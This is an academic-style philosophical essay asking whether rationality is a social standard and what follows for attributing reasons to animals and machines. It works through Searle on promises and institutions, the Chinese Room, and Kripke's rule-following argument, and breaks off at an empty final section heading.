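# Whether rationality is a social standard, and what that means for attributing reasons to non-human agents

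## What it is to attribute a reason, and what might be social about it

People explain one another's actions by giving reasons, as when they say that someone left early because the trains were on strike. They also explain the behaviour of dogs, chess programs and chatbots this way, and philosophers disagree about whether doing so is legitimate. Some hold that being rational, or having beliefs and desires at all, depends on norms or institutions that a community shares. On that view, a creature or machine outside every community has reasons only figuratively. Others hold that an agent has reasons if its behaviour makes sense in light of them, or if it has the right kind of internal states, whether or not it belongs to a community. The dispute draws on the philosophy of mind, which studies what beliefs and desires are, and on the theory of normativity, which studies what makes one thing count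 in favour of another. Much of the dispute depends on how people use the words "reason", "rational" and "social", each of which has several meanings.

Take an ordinary explanation: she took the umbrella because it looked like rain. The sentence mentions only the weather, but it explains what she did only if certain things are true of her. She believed that rain was likely, she believed that an umbrella would keep the water off, and she did not want to get wet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out with the same example, someone who likes getting wet may expect rain just as firmly and leave the umbrella at home, so the belief has no fixed signature in behaviour. Beliefs and desires are intentional states, which in philosophers' usage means that they are about something. (It does not mean "deliberate". An intention is one kind of intentional state, and so is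 a fear.)

"Her reason" can mean two things. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone notices it. Coming rain is a reason for her to take the umbrella even if she never looks out of the window. A motivating reason is the consideration she acts on, and it may be false or bad. If the dark sky was really smoke from a distant fire, the weather gave her no normative reason to take the umbrella, but her motivating reason was still that rain was coming, as she believed.

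The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes the same distinction using Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the normative reason he thinks he has does not exist, even setting aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. That fact plays no part in his deliberation, which is about Desdemona and not his own mind. Some philosophers would call the infidelity a merely apparent reason, because only a fact can favour or explain anything. Under either label, attributing a motivating reason goes well beyond saying that the behaviour had a cause, because it means attributing a state with a particular content and holding that this content guided the agent.

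### There being a reason, responding to it, acting for it

Three facts are easy to confuse: that there is a reason for a thing to do something, that the thing responds to that reason, and that it acts for that reason.

Very little may be required for there to be a reason. In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2024) rejects the view, there called the standard picture, that there can be normative reasons only for agents. An agent here is something that can do at least rudimentary practical reasoning, that is, work out what to do (Watkins, *Within 'Reason'*, doctoral thesis, 2023). Watkins thinks there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey when the prey stimulates it, though neither can work anything out.

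If that is right, it is a problem for a popular family of theories. Some philosophers hold that a normative reason is a fact that could serve as a premise in good reasoning about what to do. Bernard Williams similarly held that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead to the action from motivations the person already has. A smoke detector doesn't reason from premises and has no motivations. So if smoke is a reason for it to sound, that can't be because of any role the smoke plays in the detector's own reasoning. A defender of these theories might appeal to someone else's reasoning, such as the householder's, but the flytrap has no user whose reasoning could play that role.

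Many philosophers would object at an earlier point. Robertson, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, describes as common the thesis that you have a reason to do something only if you can act for that reason, and finds it among Kantians and Aristotelians as well as followers of Hume. The idea is that practical reasons should be sensitive to what is a live possibility for whoever has them. Williams accepted a version, and as Sinclair notes in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting for those Reasons* (2016), it restricts the range of reasons an agent can have. A flytrap cannot act for any reason, so by this test it has none. Perhaps one side is asking what there is reason for the trap to do, and the other what reasons the trap has. Whoever is right, a true statement that there is a reason for the trap to close would not show whether the trap has a mind.

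Responding to a reason takes more, because the behaviour has to depend on the fact that favours it. A smoke detector meets this condition in a thin way, since smoke sets it off, though steam sometimes does too. Animals meet it in a richer way. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes reflexes and learned responses to stimuli, which associations can explain, from purposive action, in which an agent fits what it does to a purpose. On this account, infants, dogs and rats act purposively and are "responsive to reasons, but never knowingly". Their actions occur because those actions are in fact reasonable. Adults often act this way too. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without any view on whether the point is to reach the stop in time or to get the driver to notice and wait.

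An agent acts for a reason, in Butterfill's sense, when the action occurs partly because the agent takes it to be reasonable. This leaves open what makes a particular consideration the agent's reason. Suppose that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. The fact that Sarah likes lilies would justify the purchase, and so would the fact that she appreciates being given flowers of any sort. On the view Butterfill calls Mentalist, Ashwin's state of mind determines which fact is his reason, so her liking lilies is his reason if he acts on the belief that she likes them. The Teleologist holds that the function of the action determines this, so her liking lilies is his reason if buying lilies normally achieves his purpose only if she likes them. Butterfill thinks the Teleologist's answer fits unreflective actions and the Mentalist's fits actions done for reasons.

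Not everyone draws the line where Butterfill does. Donald Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason sees something in favour of the action. Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios from a brute disposition, seeing nothing in favour of it, supports this view, since the man does not seem to act for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that animals and young children might act for reasons while lacking the concepts to represent their actions as good. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, holds that a reason can be the animal's own even if the animal has never conceptualised it. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, distinguishes the capacity to deliberate and act on the result from the capacity to respond to reasons as reasons, and looks for ways to avoid the common conclusion that practical reasoning always involves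 seeing a justification. On all these accounts, the woman with the umbrella acts for a reason and the smoke detector does not, but the case of a dog that fetches its lead is disputed.

### Coherence, means and ends, responsiveness

"Rational" also has more than one meaning. In one sense, it means that an agent's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Her beliefs don't fit together, and an observer can see this without knowing which of them is false, what evidence she has, or anything else about her situation.

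Taking the means to one's ends is a second standard, and it overlaps with coherence. A person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and yet does not intend the means. If she thinks she could get to Alaska either by air or by sea, she can intend the trip and refuse to fly without being incoherent. But a person can be coherent and still have no reason to do what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing it is gin. Her intention coheres with everything she believes and wants, but on a theory that ties reasons to what would actually satisfy her desires, she has no reason to form it. A madman who wants nuclear war and intends to press the button that will start it is right about the means, but on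 theories that tie reasons to value, it is still not true that he ought to press it.

These cases leave out responsiveness to reasons, which philosophers also call substantive rationality. When we call it irrational to believe in astrology, or to gamble one's life savings on a horse race, we normally mean that there are strong reasons against it. The believer in astrology may still have consistent attitudes. But an agent may have no way of knowing the relevant facts. If Lois eats a piece of fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella, she has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is hardly irrational. Those who define rationality as responsiveness therefore usually count only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. Someone can also be incoherent even though none of their attitudes, taken singly, goes against their reasons. Suppose your reasons allow you to go to the supermarket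 but do not require it, and to get there you must get on your bike now. It is permissible to intend to shop, and also permissible to have no intention of getting on your bike, but it is incoherent to combine the two while believing that the bike is necessary.

To judge whether an unfamiliar agent's attitudes cohere, an observer needs to know what those attitudes are but can stay neutral about what is worth wanting. To judge whether the agent responds well to reasons, the observer also needs some view of what counts in favour of what for an agent of that kind.

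### Three ways in which rationality might be social

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the possibility that logic and probability theory are products of long public argument and refinement rather than mechanisms built into each human mind. Even if this is true, the standards could apply to everyone and everything once people had worked them out. The philosophical dispute is over whether rationality depends on society in some stronger way than this historical one, and there are three claims to distinguish.

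According to the institution claim, some reasons exist only because of social institutions. John Searle's central example is the reason a promise creates. The philosopher Arto Laitinen mentions the reason to drive on the right, or the left, because the law requires it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* mentions the reason to greet a stranger with a handshake in Britain and with a kiss on both cheeks in some other countries. If the claim is true, an animal that hatched alone on an island and has never met another has no promises to keep and no laws to obey. The claim leaves open whether the animal has reasons to drink when it is thirsty and to get out of the sun.

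The much stronger membership claim is that only a participant in a shared, norm-governed practice can have reasons or intentional states at all. Beasley, in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*, describes a view like this, on which "original" intentionality belongs to social linguistic practices and other things have only a "derived" kind. A shopping list has the derived kind, because its marks are about milk only because people use them that way. Beasley cites John Haugeland and Robert Brandom for the vocabulary and would prefer to drop it. If the membership claim is true, the animal on the island has no wants or beliefs, and "it is looking for water" is at best a useful figure of speech. A defender could still grant Watkins that there is a reason for the animal to drink, just as there is a reason for the flytrap to close, while denying that the animal has a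 reason in mind or acts for one.

According to the relativity claim, each society fixes what counts as rational, and societies can differ. They might differ about evidence, so that consulting an oracle is a good way to find something out in one society and a bad way in another. More radically, they might differ about coherence, so that one society permits a contradiction that others forbid. The island animal belongs to no society, so it has no standard of its own. Either there is no answer to whether it is rational, or observers judge it by their own society's standard, and observers from another society could judge it differently without being wrong. In either case, the animal can still have beliefs and desires.

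None of these claims entails another. Someone who thinks that promises create reasons only where the institution of promising exists can still hold that a solitary animal drinks because it is thirsty, and so reject the membership claim. She can also reject relativity, because a single standard can favor different actions where customs differ. For example, the standard of doing what will put a stranger at ease favors a handshake in one country and a kiss in another.

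The membership claim leaves open what the norms of a practice have to be. Its defenders can maintain that any genuine practice forbids contradiction, in which case one must belong to some society but it does not matter which. They also have a reason to avoid relativity. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* discusses Haugeland's objection to accounts on which a person is mistaken when they depart from the communal norm, and treats such accounts as unable to explain how everyone might be wrong. Defenders of the membership claim who want to allow for universal error must therefore find a standard other than the community's verdict.

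The membership claim does not entail the institution claim either, because a condition for having reasons need not be what makes a given fact a reason. A person has to be alive to have a reason to take an umbrella, but the rain is what favours taking it. Similarly, a philosopher could make membership a condition for having any reasons and still hold that the harm of breaking a promise is what gives someone a reason to keep it. A relativist could say the same about promises. She could also accept that the island animal has a full mental life, and hold only that the verdict on its rationality depends on which society is judging.

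### Two accounts that do without membership

Anyone who rejects the membership claim needs another account of what it takes to have intentional states. According to interpretivism, which Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended in different forms, an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. This account presupposes rationality, since to attribute a belief to something is to expect it to act sensibly given that belief. If two incompatible interpretations fit equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. The opposing view is that intentional states are real inner states, independent of any interpreter. In its most common form, a creature believes something when it has an inner representation with that content that plays the right part in inference and action. Fred Dretske, who held a view of this type, considered marine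 bacteria whose internal magnets steer them towards deeper water and away from the oxygen that poisons them. He thought that the magnets represent a direction but that the bacteria lack full beliefs, which require a connected set of such systems, acquired partly through learning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case on which the two accounts can disagree. Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown, steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. For an interpretivist, his conduct is enough to show that he believes tax returns are normally due on April 15. For someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations, his conduct is strong evidence, but whether he has the belief depends on what is going on inside him. By then Rudolfo also has a place in American society, so a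 defender of the membership claim could grant him beliefs too. It is harder for that defender to say what he believed in the spacecraft, if he had never belonged to a community before he landed.

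## A promise: Searle on institutions and reasons

Most people accept the institution claim for promises, which is that whoever makes a promise acquires a new reason. John Searle, an American philosopher of language and mind, wrote about promises from the 1960s until the 2010s, and they are central to his theories of institutions and rational action. His writings support the institution claim but contradict most of a stronger claim that readers often also attribute to him, that institutions constitute rationality and intentional states. This stronger claim would be a version of the membership claim.

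### From the words to the obligation

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to refute a thesis that philosophers trace to David Hume, that purely factual statements never entail a statement about what someone ought to do. His counterexample has five steps:

1. Jones says to another man, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay him five dollars.
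3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Getting from the words to the promise takes two extra premises. One is the fact about English that anyone who says these words in the right conditions makes a promise. The other is that the conditions are right: both men are conscious and speak English, and Jones is not joking, acting in a play or under hypnosis. Searle regards both premises as empirical. He thinks the next step, from the promise to the obligation, is true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. This distinguishes a promise from a statement of intention, which may raise the same expectations in the hearer.

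The last two steps hold only if other things are equal, since something may cancel or outweigh the obligation. Searle argues that this condition requires no value judgement when nobody has a reason to offer against paying, because there is then nothing to evaluate. The conclusion that Jones ought to pay is also unconditional, so it doesn't depend on whether he wants to keep his friends.

An obvious objection is that the argument relies on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle answers that this principle is a tautology, and that it seems to be more than that because people confuse two questions. One is whether we should have an institution of promising, which is a real question that we ask from outside the institution. The other is whether one ought to keep a promise, which, once we are inside the institution, is like asking whether triangles have three sides.

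A further objection matters more for attributing reasons. An anthropologist could state all five steps as a report of what some tribe calls "promising" and "obligation", without agreeing that anyone ought to do anything. Searle accepts that such a neutral report is possible but denies that this makes the original argument invalid. He seems right about that. But suppose that in some society touching your hat to a man counts as undertaking to fight him. An observer could work out that a man who has just touched his hat "ought" to fight, and still think he has no reason to. The derivation shows what an institution requires of the people in it. Whether they have a normative reason to comply also depends on whether the institution, or their own undertaking, has any real claim on them. Hardly anyone doubts that promises have such a claim, but it is not true by definition.

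### From the obligation to the desire

Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) explains how making certain noises can create an obligation, restating the answer he gave in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people go on treating the line as a boundary that they are not supposed to cross. The stones can now keep people out only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status. Searle calls a function that depends on this kind of acceptance a status function, and gives the underlying rule the form "X counts as Y in context C". Such rules can be stacked. Certain noises count as an English sentence, saying the sentence counts as making a promise, and making a promise of the right sort counts as entering a contract.

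A status carries what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. Someone who recognises the line of stones as a boundary thereby recognises a reason not to cross it, even if they would like to. This reason is desire-independent, meaning that it binds an agent whatever the agent wants.

Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, applies this to a talk he has promised to give. On the morning of the talk he may feel like staying in bed or going to a museum, but he still has a reason to give it. Recognising that reason may also make him want to give the talk, in which case the obligation explains the desire. In the umbrella case the order seems to be reversed, since the woman's wish to stay dry helps explain why rain gives her a reason to take the umbrella. An observer who said that Searle gave the talk because he wanted to would be right about his state of mind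 but would leave out why he wanted to.

Searle calls such reasons desire-independent even though people strongly want money and high office. He argues that these things are worth wanting only because other people recognise reasons that do not depend on their own desires. A banknote would be useless to its owner if shopkeepers accepted it only when they wanted to.

*Rational action entails rational desire* (2003), a critical review of Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001), denies that such reasons are part of the concept of rationality and proposes to put rational desire at the centre instead. On a view like this, Searle gives the talk because he wants to keep his word, and it is rational for him to want that. If this desire is rational only because of his other desires, such as the desire that people should trust him, then it is hard to explain why he should keep a promise that he made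 to a dying friend and that nobody else knows about. If it is rational because he promised, then the promise is a reason to give the talk whatever else he wants, and the view is very close to Searle's.

### The classical model and the gap

In *Rationality in Action*, Searle argues against what he calls the Classical Model of Rationality, which combines six assumptions. Tuomela's (2002) review of the book lists them, and the course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses* summarise Searle's answers.

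| Assumption of the classical model | Searle's answer |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause rational actions. | They usually leave the decision open. They may determine what an addict does, but someone deciding how to vote has to suppose that the matter is still unsettled. |
| Being rational means obeying special rules. | If an inference needed a rule to make it valid, that rule would need another, and so on for ever. The content of the premises makes it valid. |
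| Rationality is a separate faculty. | Anyone who has beliefs, desires and a language is already subject to rational constraints. |
| Weakness of will occurs only if something is wrong with the psychological states that lead to the action. | It is always possible, because those states do not determine the action. |
| Practical reasoning starts from the agent's basic ends, which reason cannot criticise. | Someone who orders a beer and drinks it has a reason to pay, whatever his ends are. |
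| The agent's basic desires must be consistent. | Conflicting desires are normal, and the task of rationality is to decide between them. |

Tuomela suspects that Searle is attacking a straw man. He doubts that any current philosopher holds all six assumptions, and points out that most theories of action now give intentions a large role alongside beliefs and desires. The complaint is fair, but it barely affects the point about promises. Only the assumption about basic ends excludes desire-independent reasons, and many philosophers who reject the rest of the model accept something like that assumption.

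Several of Searle's answers rely on what he calls the gap. When we deliberate, we do not normally experience our beliefs and desires as sufficient to cause our decision. We can also decide to act but not start, or start but not finish. Searle takes this experience as evidence that rational action lacks sufficient psychological causes. In another review of *Rationality in Action*, Bortolotti objects that someone might have the same experience even if one of many belief-desire pairs caused the action, since a different pair would have led to a different action. She also suggests that the feeling of choosing between desires might come from a further desire about which of them to act on. She admits that this suggestion could lead to a regress, but thinks Searle should have considered it. Tuomela adds that once an agent has formed an intention and carried it out, the gaps have closed, and the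 agent's state of mind can count as a sufficient cause of that particular action.

Promises can create reasons even if Searle is wrong about the gap. A person whose every action had a sufficient cause could still understand that she had made a promise, and keep it for that reason. But Searle also makes the gap part of his definition of a reason for action, which requires the agent to regard the reason as causally insufficient for acting. Tuomela objects that this requirement is too sophisticated for children, who may still act for reasons. Searle could reply that a child need only experience her choices as open, without having any view about causes. Children would then meet the definition, and perhaps many animals would too.

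### What a chimpanzee lacks

In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees stack boxes and use sticks to reach bananas. Searle accepts that this is a kind of rationality, but denies that all human rationality is a more elaborate version of it. According to Bortolotti, Searle thinks that "clever chimpanzees" lack an awareness of motivating factors other than desires and a proper regard for their long-term interests, and that language makes both possible for us.

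The argument about obligations is the more developed of the two. Searle says that his dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. A touchdown is a physical event plus a status that people represent it as having, and nothing in the physical event supplies that status. Thinking of a touchdown therefore requires some symbol for the status, though not a full language with relative clauses. Similarly, if I promise today to help you next week, I am still under the obligation while we are both asleep, and Searle thinks this is possible only because words or other symbols represent it. Chimpanzees may respond correctly to a dominant male, but Searle thinks they do not regard themselves as having duties to that male.

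Searle presents this as a conceptual distinction and a guess about which side animals fall on. If some primates turn out to have obligations, he says, "so much the better for them". Experiments on apes could therefore show that he is wrong about chimpanzees without showing that the distinction is wrong.

Searle also thinks that needs can be desire-independent reasons, so that one person's pain may give another a reason to help. If so, there could be a reason to help an injured chimpanzee, and perhaps a reason for another chimpanzee to help it. On his account, the second chimpanzee lacks the capacity to recognise such a reason and act on it, but he does not deny that it has beliefs, desires and intentions. He even thinks that animals can share intentions, and he gives a pack of wolves hunting together as an example of a social fact without any institution.

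### Do institutions constitute rationality?

The case for the stronger reading starts with language, which Searle calls the fundamental social institution. He argues that people could have a language without money or government, but not the reverse. In his later work he adds that people create and maintain every other institutional fact by representing it as already existing, as a chairman does when he adjourns a meeting by saying it is adjourned. In a passage quoted in *Searle on social ontology* (2011), he exempts language itself because people would already need a language to declare one into existence.

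Searle also thinks that anyone who uses a language takes on commitments. Berdini, in *Rationality as the Normative Dimension of Speech Acts*, quotes him as saying in *Making the Social World* (2010) that "language is the basic form of public deontology". Making a statement commits the speaker to its truth, just as making a promise commits the speaker to keeping it, and no one can do either without taking on the commitment. Berdini agrees that the commitment is internal to the act but thinks Searle is wrong about its source. The rules for using "The door is open" do not determine whether a speaker is making an assertion, a threat or a request, so she traces the commitment to the more basic presumption that the other person is rational.

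Searle's argument for altruism seems to give language an even larger role. As Tuomela reconstructs it, when I say that I am in pain, I use a word that applies to everyone on the same conditions. I also say that I need help because I am in pain, and that you therefore have a reason to help me. Since these words are general too, I must accept that when you are in pain, I have a reason to help you. Tuomela replies that the generality of the words does not establish this conclusion. It follows only if one person's need gives other people a reason, and someone who believed this could apply it to everyone without mentioning language. If he is right, the argument does not support the idea that reasons come from language.

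On Searle's view, language makes a large class of human reasons possible. It also makes some intentional states possible, since nobody could believe that a touchdown had been scored without some way of representing touchdowns. But Searle's theory rules out the idea that language or any other institution makes beliefs and desires possible in general, because it explains institutions in terms of people's attitudes. A piece of paper is money because people think of it and treat it as money, so the fact that it is money is observer-relative. Searle says the attitudes themselves are not observer-relative, since I can think that the paper is money whether or not anyone thinks that I think so. In *Rationality in Action* he writes that with institutions, "the ontology derives from the intentionality". If institutions in turn constituted all intentional states, the explanation would be circular.

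In a 1990 article quoted in Kaufmann's *Self-in-a-Vat* (2005), Searle says that he could have all the intentional states he has even if he were a brain in a vat and other people were an illusion. This is incompatible with the membership claim. Robert Brandom, who defends a version of that claim, holds that having beliefs depends on taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. On Searle's view, an animal that has lived its whole life alone on an island can want water and believe that there is some behind the rocks, but it can't have obligations to anyone.

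According to the course notes on his first chapter, Searle also holds that standards of rationality, like standards of truth, are the same in every culture rather than set by each society, and that people disagree about what is rational because they have different interests. Societies can still have different institutions. When the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo objected that the people she studied made few promises, Searle replied that he had been describing what language makes possible, and that a classification of animals is no worse because there are no tigers at the South Pole.

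### The rune case and the self

Barry Smith tests this combination of views with an invented case in *Rationality in action* (2001), a symposium by Searle, Smith and colleagues. Suppose everybody in China believes that a shaman can tell whether a person is guilty by throwing bamboo sticks and reading the pattern. If guilt is an institutional fact, and institutional facts are whatever people collectively take them to be, then a person is guilty whenever the sticks fall in a certain way, which seems absurd. Smith considers the reply that "guilty" has two senses, so that a man who stabbed his wife may be guilty in one sense even if a court finds him not guilty in the other. But even in the first sense, he argues, a guilty person must have committed a crime, and the community determines which acts are crimes. In a society that made nodding one's head a crime, people who nodded would be guilty,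 although we would prefer to say that they merely count as guilty there.

Searle replies that he was not offering a theory of guilt or of morality. It is a brute fact that someone did something intentionally, and an institutional fact that doing it is a crime. His theory leads us to expect that institutional facts will vary between societies. The shaman's clients have "irrational criteria" for deciding who is guilty.

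Searle's answer fits his view that standards of rationality are universal, but it concedes much of what Smith argued. Everyone in the imagined society accepts the sticks, so none of its institutions makes it irrational to rely on the sticks. Smith concluded that Searle had overlooked facts about the space of reasons (the domain in which people justify and challenge claims) that hold whatever people believe. Searle seems to need at least one such fact to call the criteria irrational. He can accept it without giving up his account of money or promises, but he then needs something other than collective acceptance to explain why some reasons are good ones.

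Kaufmann makes the opposite criticism, that Searle is too individualistic. In *Rationality in Action*, Searle says that the essential source of an obligation is the self, and he treats the institution of promising as a means by which free agents bind themselves. He writes that a reason is a reason for me because "I have freely created it as a reason for me". Kaufmann thinks this makes desire-independence incoherent. She argues that when a customer orders a beer, the obligation to pay is part of ordering it, and the customer does not have to add it by an act of will. She concludes that reasons for acting belong to a community, to a "we" and not an "I".

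Searle can answer part of this charge from his own account, because someone may be free to take on an obligation but not free to drop it. Jones can choose whether to promise, but once he has promised he cannot cancel the obligation by changing his mind. If he refuses to recognise it, he might not act on it, but it still exists. The charge is stronger for obligations that nobody chose. Kaufmann cites Leo Zaibert, who says that he never promised not to injure other people and is nevertheless committed to not doing so. Searle could appeal to his argument for altruism here, but if Tuomela is right, that argument relies on the needs of other people and not on anything the agent has undertaken. Even so, the example does not prove that reasons belong to a community, since the harm to the victim might be reason enough.

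### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument against machine minds, published in 1980, is directed at what he called strong AI, the view that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind. The argument doesn't rely on the idea that computers lack beliefs because they don't belong to a society, though one would expect it to if Searle believed that institutions constitute intentional states.

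Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, which he does not know are questions. He finds the matching shapes in the rulebook and passes out whatever characters it tells him to. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Like a computer running a program, he manipulates symbols by their shape. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

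Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the boxes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Critics can respond that the memorised rules might support a second mind that understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

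Lack of membership in a community plays no part in that exchange, whoever wins it. The man in the room already belongs to a community. He speaks English and can make promises and owe money, but none of this makes him understand Chinese. Searle thinks intentional states are biological phenomena that brains produce, much as stomachs produce digestion. He allows that an artificial machine could have them too, if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

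Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from two other things described in similar words. If I am thirsty, I want water whatever anyone thinks about me, so my thirst has intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its meaning is observer-relative. If I say that my lawn is thirsty, I am speaking figuratively, since the lawn wants nothing. Searle holds that the symbols in a computer have observer-relative meaning, like the French sentence, and that much of our talk about what computers "think" is figurative, like talk of a thirsty lawn. Haugeland and Brandom, as Beasley describes them, also distinguish original from derived intentionality, but they locate the original kind in social practices rather than, as Searle does, in individual brains.

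Searle also says that all functions are observer-relative. He argues that we call pumping blood the heart's function only because we value life. Someone who valued thumping sounds above everything else, as a way of praising God, would say that the heart's function was to thump. If Searle is right, what a flytrap or a smoke detector is supposed to do also depends on what observers value. An account like Watkins's, on which there are reasons for such things to act, could then not use their functions as an observer-independent basis for those reasons.

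Searle's theory allows a machine to have obligations of a kind. He points out that a corporation can sign contracts and owe money, although there is no physical object that is the corporation. On his account, it has these powers because people accept its legal status, and it does not need a mind of its own. A legislature could presumably give a computer the same status, and the computer would then owe whatever the law said it owed. But the computer might still have no beliefs or desires, and it might be unable to act for the reason that it was in debt. Printing the words "I hereby promise" would also not be enough for a computer to make a promise, because one of Searle's 1964 conditions is that the speaker is conscious.

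## Adding 68 and 57: does following a rule take a community?

Searle assumes that people's words and thoughts have definite contents. A promise to pay five dollars is about five dollars, and a brain in a vat could think about water. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what gives words and thoughts their contents, and set out an argument that nothing about a person considered alone can do so. If the argument works, it gives the membership claim the most general support possible, because it applies to anything that means or thinks anything. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and did not say whether he accepted it himself. Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein did.

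### The sceptic's question

Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, because there is no largest number. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should say 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen asks what makes her so sure that she meant plus.

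The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and doubts only that she meant plus. He also grants that her memory is perfect, and he lets her cite any fact about her past behaviour or her mind. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that if she can't justify her claim even with all the facts available, there is no fact for her to have known. In that case, no fact makes it true that she means plus today either. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis wild and no doubt false, but he asks what fact makes it false.

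Her past answers don't settle which function she meant, because they all involved numbers below 57 and fit both. She might say that she learned a general procedure: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the usual result unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. If she explains "count" in other words, he can reinterpret those too. A picture in her mind wouldn't settle it either, since she could apply it in more than one way.

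A more promising answer is that she means plus because she is disposed to give the sum. This covers problems she has never met, since she would have said 125 if someone had asked her yesterday. Kripke has three objections to this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

- **Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Everything she is disposed to do then fits both.
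- **Error.** People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and computes it perfectly.
- **Normativity.** A disposition concerns what she will say. What she means is supposed to determine what she should say.

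The problem of error also arises for machines. *The Individual Strikes Back* (Blackburn, 1984) describes a calculator that is supposed to add but computes a different function because of a hardware mistake, and another that was designed to compute that function. The two could be physically identical, so only something outside them, such as what their designers wanted, makes the first one faulty.

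Finally, she could say that meaning plus by "+" is a basic state that nothing else explains. Kripke thinks this reply is desperate. It leaves unclear how a state of a finite mind could contain the right answers to infinitely many addition problems, and how she could know she was in that state.

### The community answer

The sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke calls this "insane and intolerable", and it also undermines itself, because if it were true, the words that state it would mean nothing. In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded, but we can still explain when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, and why saying so is useful. We may say that the woman means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy problems, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. This is useful because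 we rely on one another's answers. A customer who gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" needs the grocer to count and sort as the customer does.

If we consider a person entirely alone, whatever seems right to her is right, so following a rule is no different from only thinking that she follows one. Other people make the two different, because they can say that she is wrong even when she feels sure.

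The same argument seems to apply to reasoning. Suppose she believes the match is off if it is raining, sees that it is raining, and concludes that the match is off. All her inferences so far fit the ordinary rule for "if", but they also fit rules that differ from it in cases she has never met. On the community answer, we may say that she reasons by the ordinary rule if she draws the conclusions we would draw. Her motivating reasons raise the same problem. If we say she took an umbrella because of the rain, we attribute to her a belief about rain, and the sceptic can ask what makes it a belief about rain rather than about something that has coincided with rain until now.

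One way to resist this extension is to reject the assumption that reasoning consists in following rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Boghossian later argued that this assumption, together with a natural picture of how rules guide us, leads to a regress. To apply the rule that I should answer every email on receipt, I have to infer from it, and from the fact that this is an email, that I should answer this one. If that inference requires another rule, I need a further inference to apply that rule, and so on. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, thinks it may be better to deny that every inference involves following a rule. Searle's claim that the content of the premises makes an inference valid also suggests this. But denying that inference requires rules does not answer the sceptic's question about what that content is.

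The other is the step from words to thoughts. Boghossian argued in 1989 that scepticism about meaning has to cover both, because beliefs, like words, have conditions under which they are correct, and the same candidates seem unable to fix them. Reiland replies that people use words intentionally, so what a word means to a speaker must be able to guide her in using it. But not all mental representation can be an intentional action, because acting intentionally already requires representing things. The demand for guidance therefore applies to speech but not to every kind of thought. If Reiland is right, some of Kripke's objections do not apply to a creature that perceives and thinks but does not speak, although the problems of finitude and error remain.

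### Is a community any better placed than one person?

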